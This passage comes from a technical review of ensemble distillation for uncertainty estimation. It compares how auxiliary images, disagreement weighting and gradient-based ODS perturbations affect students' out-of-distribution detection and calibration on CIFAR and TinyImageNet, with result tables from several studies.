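The auxiliary images clearly helped the Dirichlet student for both CIFAR ensembles. With CIFAR-10 against LSUN, its AUROC by total uncertainty rose from 91.5% to 94.4%, close to the ensemble's 94.5%. With CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, its AUROC by knowledge uncertainty rose from 77.2% to 80.5%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the ensemble's 81.7%. The student figures are averages over three training runs, and most of the gains exceed the variation between runs. Each dataset had only one ensemble, so the results don't show how much the gains depend on the particular ensemble.

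The TinyImageNet ensemble is the exception. With LSUN as the out-of-distribution data, its Dirichlet student already matched the ensemble without auxiliary images. With CIFAR-100, adding them lowered the student's AUROC by knowledge uncertainty from 76.7% to 75.3%, further below the ensemble's 78.8%. Malinin and colleagues do not explain the drop. A lack of relevant inputs is unlikely to be the reason, because the auxiliary images came from CIFAR-10, the dataset in the experiment most similar to CIFAR-100.

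The auxiliary images helped average distillation in only one of the three cases. On CIFAR-10 they made no difference, and the student remained a worse detector than an ordinary single network. On CIFAR-100 they raised its AUROC against LSUN from 73.8% to 80.6%, close to the 82.4% the ensemble gets from total uncertainty. The ensemble scores higher, 88.4%, with knowledge uncertainty, which this student cannot represent. A Dirichlet student trained without the added images also reaches 80.6%, so in this case changing the output helped as much as changing the inputs.

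Which uncertainty measure works better for the ensemble depends on the network design. An ensemble of VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against TinyImageNet scored 81.7% with knowledge uncertainty and 76.6% with total uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues also built an ensemble of wide residual networks, which are more accurate, and it scored 81.8% with knowledge uncertainty and 87.0% with total uncertainty. A single wide residual network scored 83.9%, more than the VGG-16 ensemble did with either measure. They reported no students distilled from the wide residual ensemble, so it is unclear whether the auxiliary images would help there.

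### Calibration on ordinary test images

The picture for calibration is almost the opposite. These are the expected calibration errors, in percent, on the ordinary test images of each dataset:

| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet, auxiliary images added | Average-distilled student | Average-distilled, auxiliary images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
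| CIFAR-100 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 18.3 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.9 |

For the Dirichlet student, the auxiliary images never reduced the error, and on CIFAR-10 they raised it from 1.0% to 2.2%, the level of a single network. The student's negative log-likelihood hardly changed. The error rates of the Dirichlet students changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with auxiliary images, so accuracy doesn't explain the result.

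Malinin and colleagues suggest that we should not expect auxiliary images to improve ECE or NLL, since both are measured on familiar images and the auxiliary images teach the student about unfamiliar ones. That fits most of the table but not the average-distilled student on CIFAR-100, whose ECE dropped from 8.2% to 1.9% and whose NLL dropped from 1.06 to 0.98. The CIFAR-100 networks have never seen CIFAR-10 images and probably give flatter predictions for them than for their own training images. A student that learns from both may therefore become less confident in general, which improves calibration if the student was overconfident. Temperature scaling might have achieved the same improvement without auxiliary images, but Malinin and colleagues did not apply it to the students.

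### Why the Dirichlet student comes out too uncertain

To find out why the Dirichlet student detects unfamiliar images well but is not as well calibrated as the ensemble, Malinin and colleagues compared histograms of their uncertainties. The student's histogram was close to the ensemble's on familiar CIFAR-10 images, but on unfamiliar images the student was consistently more uncertain. Adding auxiliary images increased the student's total and data uncertainty further. It also gave the student's knowledge uncertainty a distribution shaped more like the ensemble's, but at higher values.

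Their explanation is that a Dirichlet fits the members' predictions poorly on unfamiliar images, where they may form several clusters or a crescent. The loss becomes very large if even one member's prediction falls where the student has almost no density, but it rises much less when the student puts density where there are no members. The best compromise is therefore a distribution wide enough to cover every member, including outliers.

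This effect can be strong. Suppose nine members of a ten-member ensemble predict (0.99, 0.01) over two classes and the tenth predicts (0.01, 0.99). Their average is (0.89, 0.11). The maximum-likelihood Dirichlet fit to these predictions has concentrations of about 0.74 and 0.22, and its mean is (0.77, 0.23).

| | Ensemble | Best-fitting Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first class | 0.89 | 0.77 |
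| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Data uncertainty (nats) | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge uncertainty (nats) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

A perfectly trained student would therefore report a confidence 12 points below the ensemble's. Nearly all of the excess uncertainty is data uncertainty, although no member's prediction indicated that the input was ambiguous. In the CIFAR-10 histograms, unlike in the example, the student's knowledge uncertainty was also too high. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for text, using a Dirichlet student trained on a language model's predictions for Amazon reviews. On texts from other sources, both kinds of uncertainty rose, data uncertainty slightly more.

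This misfit does little harm to detection, because a student that exaggerates the uncertainty of unfamiliar images still ranks them as more uncertain than familiar ones. It does harm calibration, which depends on the actual probabilities. Malinin and colleagues proposed more flexible outputs, such as a mixture of several Dirichlets, but did not test any.

### Prior Networks need to know which images are unfamiliar

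A Prior Network has the same Dirichlet output but is trained without an ensemble. Its target is a Dirichlet concentrated on the correct class for a training image and a flat Dirichlet for an image labeled OOD, so someone has to decide in advance which images are OOD. Distilling from an ensemble doesn't require these labels, because the members' predictions indicate how unfamiliar each image is.

Malinin and colleagues also trained Prior Networks on the same images as the students that used auxiliary data. On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network was better than every other model, including the ensemble, at detecting out-of-distribution images, with an AUROC of about 96% against both LSUN and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, it reached only 73%, compared with 80.5% for the Dirichlet student. It was poorly calibrated on both datasets, with an ECE of 12.0% on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% on CIFAR-100.

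The choice of auxiliary images probably explains the Prior Networks' weak results on CIFAR-100. The auxiliary images came from CIFAR-10, which contains trucks, while CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks. A Prior Network for CIFAR-100 has to be certain about a pickup truck and completely uncertain about a slightly larger truck, so it becomes underconfident about both. An ensemble can predict "pickup truck" for the larger one with moderate confidence, and the student copies that prediction. Malinin and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 is an unsuitable out-of-distribution set here and puts the Prior Networks at a disadvantage. The students also used batch normalization, while the Prior Networks did not. The comparison shows that an ensemble makes the choice of auxiliary images less risky, but not that Prior Networks are worse in general.

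When trained on TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 as its OOD set, the Prior Network separated TinyImageNet from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 100.0%, while no other method got above 79%. This result points to a problem with the test, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of very small photographs. The network had most likely learned to recognize that kind of image, whatever it showed. The Dirichlet student trained on the same CIFAR-10 images but did not learn this shortcut, because its target for each image was the ensemble's prediction, which was often fairly confident.

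### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used only one auxiliary set per task, so it cannot show which properties of the set matter. A larger or smaller set, images less similar to the training data, or plain noise might have given different results. The evidence that the choice matters is indirect. CIFAR-10 images helped the CIFAR-100 student but not the TinyImageNet student.

A second gap is the lack of a control for the number of images. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, as many as CIFAR-10, so adding it can double the transfer set, and with the same number of passes the student also takes more training steps. Isolating the effect of unfamiliar images would require a comparison that adds an equal number of new images of the familiar classes. This control matters because Menghani and Ravi found that a student can learn most of what it needs to know about CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100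 images alone.

The images in the detection test may also have resembled the auxiliary images. For the CIFAR-10 student, both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet consist of everyday objects and animals, so the student had trained on images similar to those in the test. LSUN contains scenes, which makes it a somewhat harder test, and the gain there was about as large. Later work on OOD detection has treated such overlap as a flaw. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides the unfamiliar data into two groups and always takes the auxiliary data from the group that the test does not use. In practice, a close match is unlikely. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that people can rarely find training examples that fully represent the unfamiliar inputs their system will meet, so they usually use a large and varied dataset as a stand-in.

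Malinin and colleagues tested calibration only on ordinary test images, not on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones, so their results do not show whether images from another dataset help calibration under dataset shift.

### Average distillation on related images

Two other groups had already used average distillation to improve uncertainty estimates, with more encouraging results. The first, Li and Hoiem, presented unlabeled images in their April 2018 paper, *G-Distillation*, as a simple solution to overconfidence on unfamiliar examples. Their conclusion changed as they extended the comparison. In the final version, *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2018), they recommend temperature scaling or, if resources allow, an ensemble of temperature-scaled networks.

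Li and Hoiem's unfamiliar examples still belong to one of the classes, so they could measure NLL and calibration on them. In the first of four tasks, networks learned to classify faces as male or female from people aged 18 to 59 and were tested on younger and older people. In the second, they learned to tell cats from dogs and were tested on breeds absent from training. The third test used new species of mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles or amphibians. In the fourth task, networks identified the objects in a photograph, and the test images came from a similar dataset that other people had collected later.

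The teacher was an ensemble of ten networks. The ordinary student learned from the ensemble's predictions and the true labels on the training images. The G-distilled student also learned from the ensemble's predictions on unlabeled images from a related dataset, such as photographs of celebrities for the face task. There were about a quarter as many unlabeled images as training images, and none overlapped with the test images. The table shows the NLL on the unfamiliar images.

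| Task | Single network | Single network, temperature-scaled | Ensemble of temperature-scaled networks | Distilled student | G-distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.542 | 0.400 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.337 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.423 | 0.295 | 0.229 | 0.332 | 0.307 |
| Animal groups | 1.128 | 0.866 | 0.772 | 0.863 | 0.830 |
| Objects | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.122 |

The unlabeled images improved the student on the first three tasks, and on faces the student beat the ensemble. On cats and dogs, however, temperature scaling did better without any extra images. The G-distilled student was well ahead of temperature scaling on faces, but most of this lead disappeared when Li and Hoiem repeated the task with a larger type of network, where the student scored 0.348 and temperature scaling 0.355. They concluded that neither form of distillation consistently outperforms temperature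 scaling.

The results for very confident errors, the problem the 2018 version aimed to solve, also depend on the task. On unfamiliar faces, 6.0% of the predictions that a single network made with at least 99% confidence were wrong. Temperature scaling reduced this to 2.3% and G-distillation to 0.1%. On unfamiliar breeds of cats and dogs, the figure was 2.2% with both methods. G-distillation also raised the error rate on familiar breeds from 1.6% to 2.1%.

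In an experiment with points in the plane, the unlabeled points covered the whole region from which the unfamiliar test points came, and the G-distilled student performed about as well as the ensemble. Li and Hoiem think the student falls short of the ensemble on photographs because no one can sample the space of unfamiliar photographs densely enough. Their explanation also fits the spiral experiment, where the added ring could surround the data.

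### New predictions for altered training images

The second group, Englesson and Azizpour (2019), used no other dataset. In *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, they distilled ensembles of 15 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the usual procedure, the student nearly matched its ensemble's NLL on CIFAR-10 test images but was too confident on photographs of street numbers. They traced part of this overconfidence to the usual practice of pairing altered copies of an image with the ensemble's prediction for the original. When they instead ran the ensemble on every altered copy and used that prediction, the student had visibly higher entropy on street numbers. Stronger alterations, of a kind that usually harms ordinary training, helped further.

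Malinin and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, average-distilled students were worse detectors than a single network, with or without auxiliary images. They note that their results for average distillation contrast with those of both groups, and that the setups, datasets and evaluations were very different. Three differences explain much of the apparent conflict.

- **Targets.** Malinin and colleagues kept the usual practice that Englesson and Azizpour abandoned, so their students learned predictions for the unaltered images.
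- **Test images.** Li and Hoiem tested on images with correct labels, where lower confidence is enough to improve NLL if the network is overconfident. Lower confidence on everything does not improve AUROC.
- **Measurement.** Englesson and Azizpour compared entropy histograms and did not compute an AUROC. Their histograms show that entropy rose on street numbers, but detection improves only if it rises more there than on ordinary images.

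The three studies are therefore compatible. Average distillation with better inputs or better targets can make a student more cautious, which helps when the task is to assign sensible probabilities. A more cautious student is not necessarily better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, an ability that only Malinin and colleagues measured directly.

### Weighting inputs by disagreement

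All the methods so far give each unlabeled input the same weight, although the members agree about many of them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unified and Effective Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, give more weight to the inputs on which the members disagree. They measure disagreement as the average KL divergence between all pairs of members,

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_j(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

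and multiply the distillation loss for an unlabeled input by $1+\lambda D(x)$, with $\lambda$ set to 10 or 15. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), $D$ is 1.76, and with $\lambda=10$ the input counts almost 19 times as much as one on which they agree. The reasoning is that when all members agree, the ensemble is no better than any one of them, and the student has little to gain from copying it.

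Wu and colleagues tested this on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They removed the labels from half of each training set and used that half as the unlabeled data. The teachers were five copies of BERT, a language model, each trained separately for the task. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a single model was right 82.9% of the time and the ensemble 84.3%. A student distilled on the labeled half reached 83.3% and one distilled on the unlabeled half 83.7%. The full method, which also weights the labeled examples by how accurate the teachers are on them, reached 84.1%. The weight for disagreement contributed more than any other weight. The student got worse again when $\lambda$ was too large.

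The better result on the unlabeled half supports the view that predictions for training inputs are poor targets. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the unlabeled texts came from the same source as the labeled ones, the student learned only the average prediction, and Wu and colleagues measured only accuracy. No one in this line of work seems to have combined disagreement weights with a Dirichlet student and images from another dataset. Such weights cannot help if the ensemble members rarely disagree. This was the case in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, where the Dirichlet student was the worst detector in the comparison.

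### Comparing sets of unlabeled images

The comparison that Malinin and colleagues did not make, between different unlabeled sets for the same task, appears in Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*. Their method estimates an ensemble's disagreement without training an ensemble. For very wide networks, there is a formula for the variance that infinitely many members would have at an input $x$. It starts from $\Theta(x,x)$, where $\Theta$ measures how similar two inputs are to an untrained network, and subtracts a term for what the training data reveal about $x$. Computing that term exactly takes too long for large datasets, so a single network $g$ learns to predict it, which gives

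$$\mathrm{Var}(x)\approx\Theta(x,x)-g(x,x).$$

Training $g$ requires the training images and a second set of images, the context set, which needs no labels. The context set has much the same role as a transfer set because it determines where $g$ learns to predict uncertainty.

Zanger and colleagues compared three context sets on four collections of small grayscale images, including handwritten digits and clothing. For each collection, the unfamiliar images came from the other three and from a distorted version of that collection. The average AUROC was 96.6% with the training images as context, 98.2% with randomly altered training images, and 98.6% with images from the same sources as the unfamiliar test images. Classification accuracy was 96.3% with all three context sets.

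An auxiliary set drawn from the same sources as the test images is the most favorable one possible, yet it added only 0.4 points to what altered training images achieved. Altered training images are always available, so it would be useful if this result held for photographs. It may not, because the images here are simple and the scores are so high that they leave little room for differences. Even with training images as context, the method beat a real ensemble of 15 networks, which had an AUROC of 94.0%. The better context set therefore improved detection by some means other than making the network more like a real ensemble.

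Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, approach the choice of inputs through theory. Their student outputs a Gaussian distribution over the members' logits. Let $\hat p_x$ be the student's distribution at a test input $x$, let $p_x$ be the correct one, and let $x'$ be the transfer input nearest to $x$. If both distributions change smoothly with the input, then

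$$d(\hat p_x,p_x)\le d(\hat p_{x'},p_{x'})+C\,\lVert x-x'\rVert ,$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions and $C$ a constant. The student's error on a new input is at most its error on the nearest transfer input plus an amount that grows with the distance between them. Park and colleagues conclude that transfer inputs should resemble the test data, and they suggest held-out images from the same source as the training images.

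That advice suits ordinary test images, which they used to measure calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For unfamiliar images, the same inequality favors auxiliary images that resemble them, since held-out images of the familiar classes may be far from them. But the inequality gives only an upper bound, and the distance between two photographs is usually large, so it cannot predict how much a particular auxiliary set will help. It also cannot explain why CIFAR-10 images made the TinyImageNet student worse at recognizing CIFAR-100.

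## Perturbing images in directions that change the teachers' outputs

Auxiliary images come from any available dataset, and the ensemble may not disagree about them. Nam and colleagues instead modified the training images, using the ensemble to choose the changes. Members that agree about an image may disagree after a small change to its pixels in the right direction. The gradient of a member's output with respect to the pixels gives such a direction, so the method needs no extra data.

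### The training procedure

The method for choosing the direction comes from research on fooling classifiers. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) introduced output diversified sampling (ODS), which makes small changes to an image to push a network's output in many different directions. ODS draws a random weight for each class and moves the image in the direction that increases the weighted sum of the network's outputs fastest, so each new draw gives a new direction.

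Nam and colleagues use ODS to train a BatchEnsemble student with one branch for each ensemble member. They apply the following procedure to each training image $x$.

1. Pick a member $m$ at random and draw a weight between −1 and 1 for each of the $K$ classes. Call the list of weights $w$.
2. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum of that member's probabilities, softened by the temperature $\tau$, and scale it to length 1:

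$$v=\frac{\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}p_m^{\tau}(x)\big)}{\big\lVert\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}p_m^{\tau}(x)\big)\big\rVert_2}.$$

3. Take a small step to the new image $\tilde x=x+\eta v$. The step size $\eta$ is 1/255, which is the gap between neighboring brightness levels when brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the change is invisible.
4. Run every member of the ensemble on $\tilde x$.
5. Train each branch to match its own member's prediction for $\tilde x$, using the one-to-one loss.

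With two classes, the weighted sum is $w_1p+w_2(1-p)$, and its gradient is $(w_1-w_2)\nabla p$. After scaling, only the sign of the step depends on the draw, so half of the steps move the image toward the other class and half move it away. With more than two classes, the draw also determines which classes the step favors.

A second version, ConfODS, multiplies the step by the chosen member's confidence, which is the probability it gives its top class. A confidence of 0.999 hardly changes the step, while 0.4 shrinks it by more than half. The smaller step is meant to avoid perturbing a low-confidence image so much that the member's prediction becomes worthless as a target.

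Since the direction changes with every draw, nobody can record the ensemble's predictions in advance. Every training step needs a gradient from one member and predictions from all of them. This slows training but doesn't affect the finished student.

### Why random noise has little effect

Adding random noise to the images would be simpler, and Nam and colleagues included Gaussian noise as a control. There is a geometric reason to expect little from it. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. If $u$ is any fixed direction of length 1 and $v$ is a random one, then on average

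$$(u\cdot v)^2=\frac{1}{3072}\approx 0.03\%.$$

A random step therefore has about 1/55 of its length along $u$. If a member's output changes fastest along $u$, a random step must be about 55 times as long as a step along $u$ to change that output by the same amount.

A random step is slightly more effective because a network has more than one output. Because the probabilities sum to 1, ten classes give at most nine independent gradient directions, and 100 classes give at most 99. On average, 0.3% of a random step's squared length lies in the space these directions span with ten classes, and 3.2% with 100. An ODS step lies entirely within this space for the member that supplied the gradient.

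Tashiro and colleagues compared ODS with Gaussian noise on ImageNet. They altered photographs with each method, using one network's gradients for ODS, and then ran a second network with a different architecture on the altered copies. The average distance between the second network's outputs was 0.79 for ODS and 0.07 for Gaussian noise.

### Using one member's gradient for the whole ensemble

The step follows one member's gradient, but all members have to supply targets for the altered image. Nam and colleagues therefore assume that the members have similar gradients, so a step that changes one member's output also changes the others'. The ImageNet measurement supports this assumption because the gradients came from one network and the outputs from another. When Tashiro and colleagues took the gradients from untrained networks, the second network's outputs did not become diverse. Training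 on similar data must therefore be what makes the networks sensitive to the same directions.

However, Tashiro and colleagues measured how much one network's output varies between altered copies of an image. Distillation needs two members to differ on the same copy. Let $z_m(x)$ be the logits of member $m$ and $J_m$ its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel. After a small step, the gap between members $m$ and $n$ is

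$$z_m(x+\eta v)-z_n(x+\eta v)\approx z_m(x)-z_n(x)+\eta\,(J_m-J_n)\,v .$$

If the two Jacobians were identical, the step would leave this gap unchanged, so similar gradients might seem undesirable.

The members can still come to disagree, because the softmax hides differences between logits when a prediction is nearly certain. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct logit leads by 8 in one member and by 6 in the other. Their probabilities for the correct class are 0.9997 and 0.9975, and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.0005 nats. A step that lowers both leads by 6 leaves them at 2 and 0, so they still differ by 2. But the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.50, and the knowledge uncertainty rises to 0.09 nats, almost 200 times as high. A shared gradient can therefore reveal a difference that already existed, and any differences between the gradients add to it.

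The assumption may fail for particular networks. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by a group that included two of the same researchers, states that gradients do not always transfer between members and that ODS then fails to produce the intended disagreement.

### Matching slopes as well as values

Nam and colleagues also interpret their method as approximate Jacobian matching, which means training a student to reproduce the slopes of its teacher's outputs along with their values. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that distillation on noisy inputs does this implicitly. Let $t_c$ and $s_c$ be the teacher's and student's outputs for class $c$, and let $\xi$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel. For small noise and networks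 that are close to linear around $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\sum_c\big(t_c(x+\xi)-s_c(x+\xi)\big)^2\approx\sum_c\big(t_c(x)-s_c(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2\sum_c\big\lVert\nabla t_c(x)-\nabla s_c(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary distillation loss, and the second penalizes differences in slope. With a single input variable, many curves pass through a few given points, but far fewer also have the right slope at each point. Srinivas and Fleuret derive a similar approximation for the cross-entropy loss.

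For a step of length $\eta$ in direction $v$, the corresponding penalty is

$$\eta^2\sum_c\big(v\cdot(\nabla t_c-\nabla s_c)\big)^2 .$$

Gaussian noise of the same typical length has $\sigma^2=\eta^2/3072$, so it spreads the penalty evenly over 3,072 directions, most of which have little effect on the teacher's output, whereas ODS concentrates the penalty on directions that affect the output of at least one member.

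Slopes are useful here because teachers with the same predictions can have different slopes. The three teachers in the earlier example, which predict $x_1+a\,x_2$, agree whenever $x_2=0$, but their slopes in the $x_2$ direction are −1, 0 and 1. If each branch of a linear student matches its teacher's slope at a single training input, the branches will reproduce the teachers' disagreement everywhere. For a deep network, the slope at a training image only describes how the output changes close to that image. The interpretation therefore explains why a student might reproduce the disagreement on slightly altered photographs, but not why it should do so on street numbers.

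Srinivas and Fleuret's own results also suggest some caution about slopes. They distilled a single CIFAR-100 classifier into a smaller network and added an explicit penalty on slopes to a loss that already used the labels and the teacher's outputs. The penalty raised the student's accuracy from 27.0% to 33.4% with five images per class, but lowered it from 56.7% to 54.6% with all 500. ODS students train on nearly the full dataset, where this experiment found no benefit for accuracy. The experiment also used only one teacher, so there was no disagreement to preserve.

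### Accuracy and calibration on ordinary test images

The main experiments used ensembles of four networks. Each member was a small residual network with about 0.47 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network with about 36.5 million for CIFAR-100. The students had four branches and barely more parameters than one member. All networks trained on 45,000 images, and the remaining 5,000 training images were used for validation. The results in this table do not use temperature scaling.

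| | Student without distillation | Distilled, no perturbation | Gaussian noise | ODS | ConfODS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 0.900 | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.680 | 0.678 | 0.676 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 9.4% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.4% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
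| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.282 | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.206 | 0.211 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-100, ODS brings the student's NLL almost level with the ensemble's, while Gaussian noise does not help. Nam and colleagues also express NLL as the number of independently trained networks whose ensemble would have the same NLL. The student distilled without perturbation matches 1.0 networks and the ODS student matches 4.0, although the second figure varies by about 1.3 between runs. On CIFAR-10, ODS raises the number from 1.3 to 1.9.

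Temperature scaling shows how much of this improvement only corrects overconfidence. After scaling, the CIFAR-100 student has an NLL of 0.744 without perturbation, 0.761 with Gaussian noise and 0.674 with ODS, compared with 0.661 for the ensemble, so ODS still closes 84% of the gap. But its advantage in ECE disappears, with the scaled student at 2.1% without perturbation and 2.6% with ODS. These figures contradict the claim by Nam and colleagues that their method improves every metric. ODS also does not raise accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it still gives higher accuracy and a better distribution of probability between the classes, neither of which a single temperature for all images could provide.

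The method also worked for smaller students. Nam and colleagues distilled the same CIFAR-100 ensemble, which has 146 million parameters, into a student with 1.5 million. Before temperature scaling, ODS reduced the student's NLL from 1.207 to 0.899 and raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.0%. On TinyImageNet, ODS reduced the NLL of a student with 9.2 million parameters from 1.782 to 1.440, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, so most of that gain may come from correcting overconfidence. The effect was smaller for a student designed to process several images at once and return a prediction for each. In single runs on CIFAR-100 with a three-member ensemble, ODS reduced that student's NLL after scaling from 0.720 to 0.692.

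In Nam and colleagues' 2022 experiments, however, ConfODS brought little or no improvement on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling.

Another control replaced the random class weights with the image's correct label, so that every step increased the classification loss. This adversarial perturbation is the standard way to make a classifier fail. The CIFAR-10 student then reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% without perturbation, and its NLL was also worse. Nam and colleagues conclude that making the members disagree can harm the student if it also makes their predictions inaccurate. They see this as a reason why scaling the step by confidence can help, although the table shows hardly any difference between ODS and ConfODS.

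They also compared ConfODS with a Dirichlet student on CIFAR-10, in single runs with temperature scaling. The Dirichlet student's NLL was 0.260 with an ensemble of four and 0.218 with an ensemble of 32. The ConfODS student reached 0.180 with an ensemble of four, but it processes each image in four branches, while a Dirichlet student needs only one pass. The comparison leaves out OOD detection, which was the Dirichlet student's strength in the experiments by Malinin and colleagues.

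### Calibration on corrupted images

Nam and colleagues also tested calibration under dataset shift, using 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The results are averages over all kinds and strengths, without temperature scaling.

| | Student without distillation | Distilled, no perturbation | Gaussian noise | ODS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 52.4% | 53.0% | 52.8% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
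| CIFAR-100, NLL | 2.953 | 2.585 | 2.654 | 2.109 | 2.091 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 25.5% | 21.6% | 21.8% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 70.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.723 | 1.485 | 1.487 | 1.406 | 1.036 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 20.4% | 19.6% | 19.4% | 17.8% | 9.3% |

On CIFAR-100, ODS halves the calibration error and brings the student close to the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the error falls by less than two points and remains almost twice the ensemble's. Accuracy on corrupted images also drops from 72.7% to 70.5%, which cancels the entire gain from distillation.

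Student size may explain part of this contrast. Stanton and colleagues found that more varied inputs are harder to fit, and the CIFAR-10 student has less than a seventieth as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 student. The two experiments also differ in number of classes and in distillation temperature, which was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

The large improvement on CIFAR-100 was also not compared with temperature scaling. On ordinary test images, scaling removed the ODS student's advantage in ECE. Scaling would probably remove less of the advantage here, since Ovadia and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on clean images helps little under strong corruption. But if it helped the student distilled without perturbation even slightly, the gap between 21.6% and 10.4% would shrink.

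### Entropy on street-number photographs

For unfamiliar inputs, Nam and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of street-number photographs, and reported the average entropy of each model's predictions in nats.

| | CIFAR-10 test images | SVHN, trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 test images | SVHN, trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, no perturbation | 0.059 | 0.381 | 0.425 | 1.226 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.061 | 0.359 | 0.446 | 1.301 |
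| ODS | 0.091 | 0.586 | 0.816 | 2.072 |
| Ensemble | 0.139 | 0.814 | 0.894 | 2.093 |

With CIFAR-100, the ODS student's entropy on street numbers nearly equals the ensemble's (2.072 compared with 2.093), even though the student trained only on CIFAR-100 photographs and invisibly altered copies of them. But its entropy on ordinary test images also almost doubled, so, as with Englesson and Azizpour's histograms, it is unclear whether detection improved.

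In the CIFAR-10 results, for example, ODS raised the average entropy by 54% on both ordinary images and street numbers. If it had raised the entropy of every image by 54%, the AUROC would not have changed.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which higher entropy did not help. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, which contains images of street numbers. MC Dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and averages the predictions, had an average entropy of 0.608 nats on the street numbers, compared with 0.480 for an ordinary network. However, its AUROC was lower, at 88.4% compared with 89.3%. Its entropy on ordinary images was also higher, at 0.120 compared with 0.073.

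The ODS student could also reach 2.072 nats without any disagreement, if all its branches made the same flat prediction. BatchEnsemble branches do not learn to disagree on their own. When Zamyatin and colleagues trained such a network without distillation, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its branches on street numbers was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for a real ensemble. The network's AUROC was no better than a single network's. Any disagreement about street numbers between the branches of an ODS student would therefore have to be learned from the ensemble, but the entropies do not show whether the branches disagree.

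*Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2025) later measured AUROC on SVHN, but it did not settle the question either. Its comparison of distillation inputs left out gradient-based perturbation because the extra backward pass greatly increases the computation needed for training.

### Perturbed text in language-model pretraining

Training a student on a teacher's predictions for altered inputs both makes the student's inputs more varied and gives it new targets. Cai, Dong and colleagues (November 2026) separate these effects in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, where they train small language models from scratch to match a larger model's next-word predictions. They use only one teacher, so they can't measure disagreement, but their controls are also relevant to ensembles.

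The smaller student had 135 million parameters and learned from a teacher with 1.7 billion. The larger had 0.5 billion and learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Cai and colleagues altered these lists in three ways. They added small random amounts of eight other tokens to each token, blended two documents position by position, or merged neighboring tokens into one position. Both teacher and student received the altered input for the first part of training, then only ordinary text.

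Merging neighboring tokens worked best. Compared with ordinary distillation, it lowered the loss on unaltered validation text by 0.025 nats for the smaller student and 0.020 for the larger. For the smaller student, this gain exceeds the 0.017 nats by which ordinary distillation had improved on training without a teacher. The larger student's average accuracy on seven language tasks also rose by about one percentage point.

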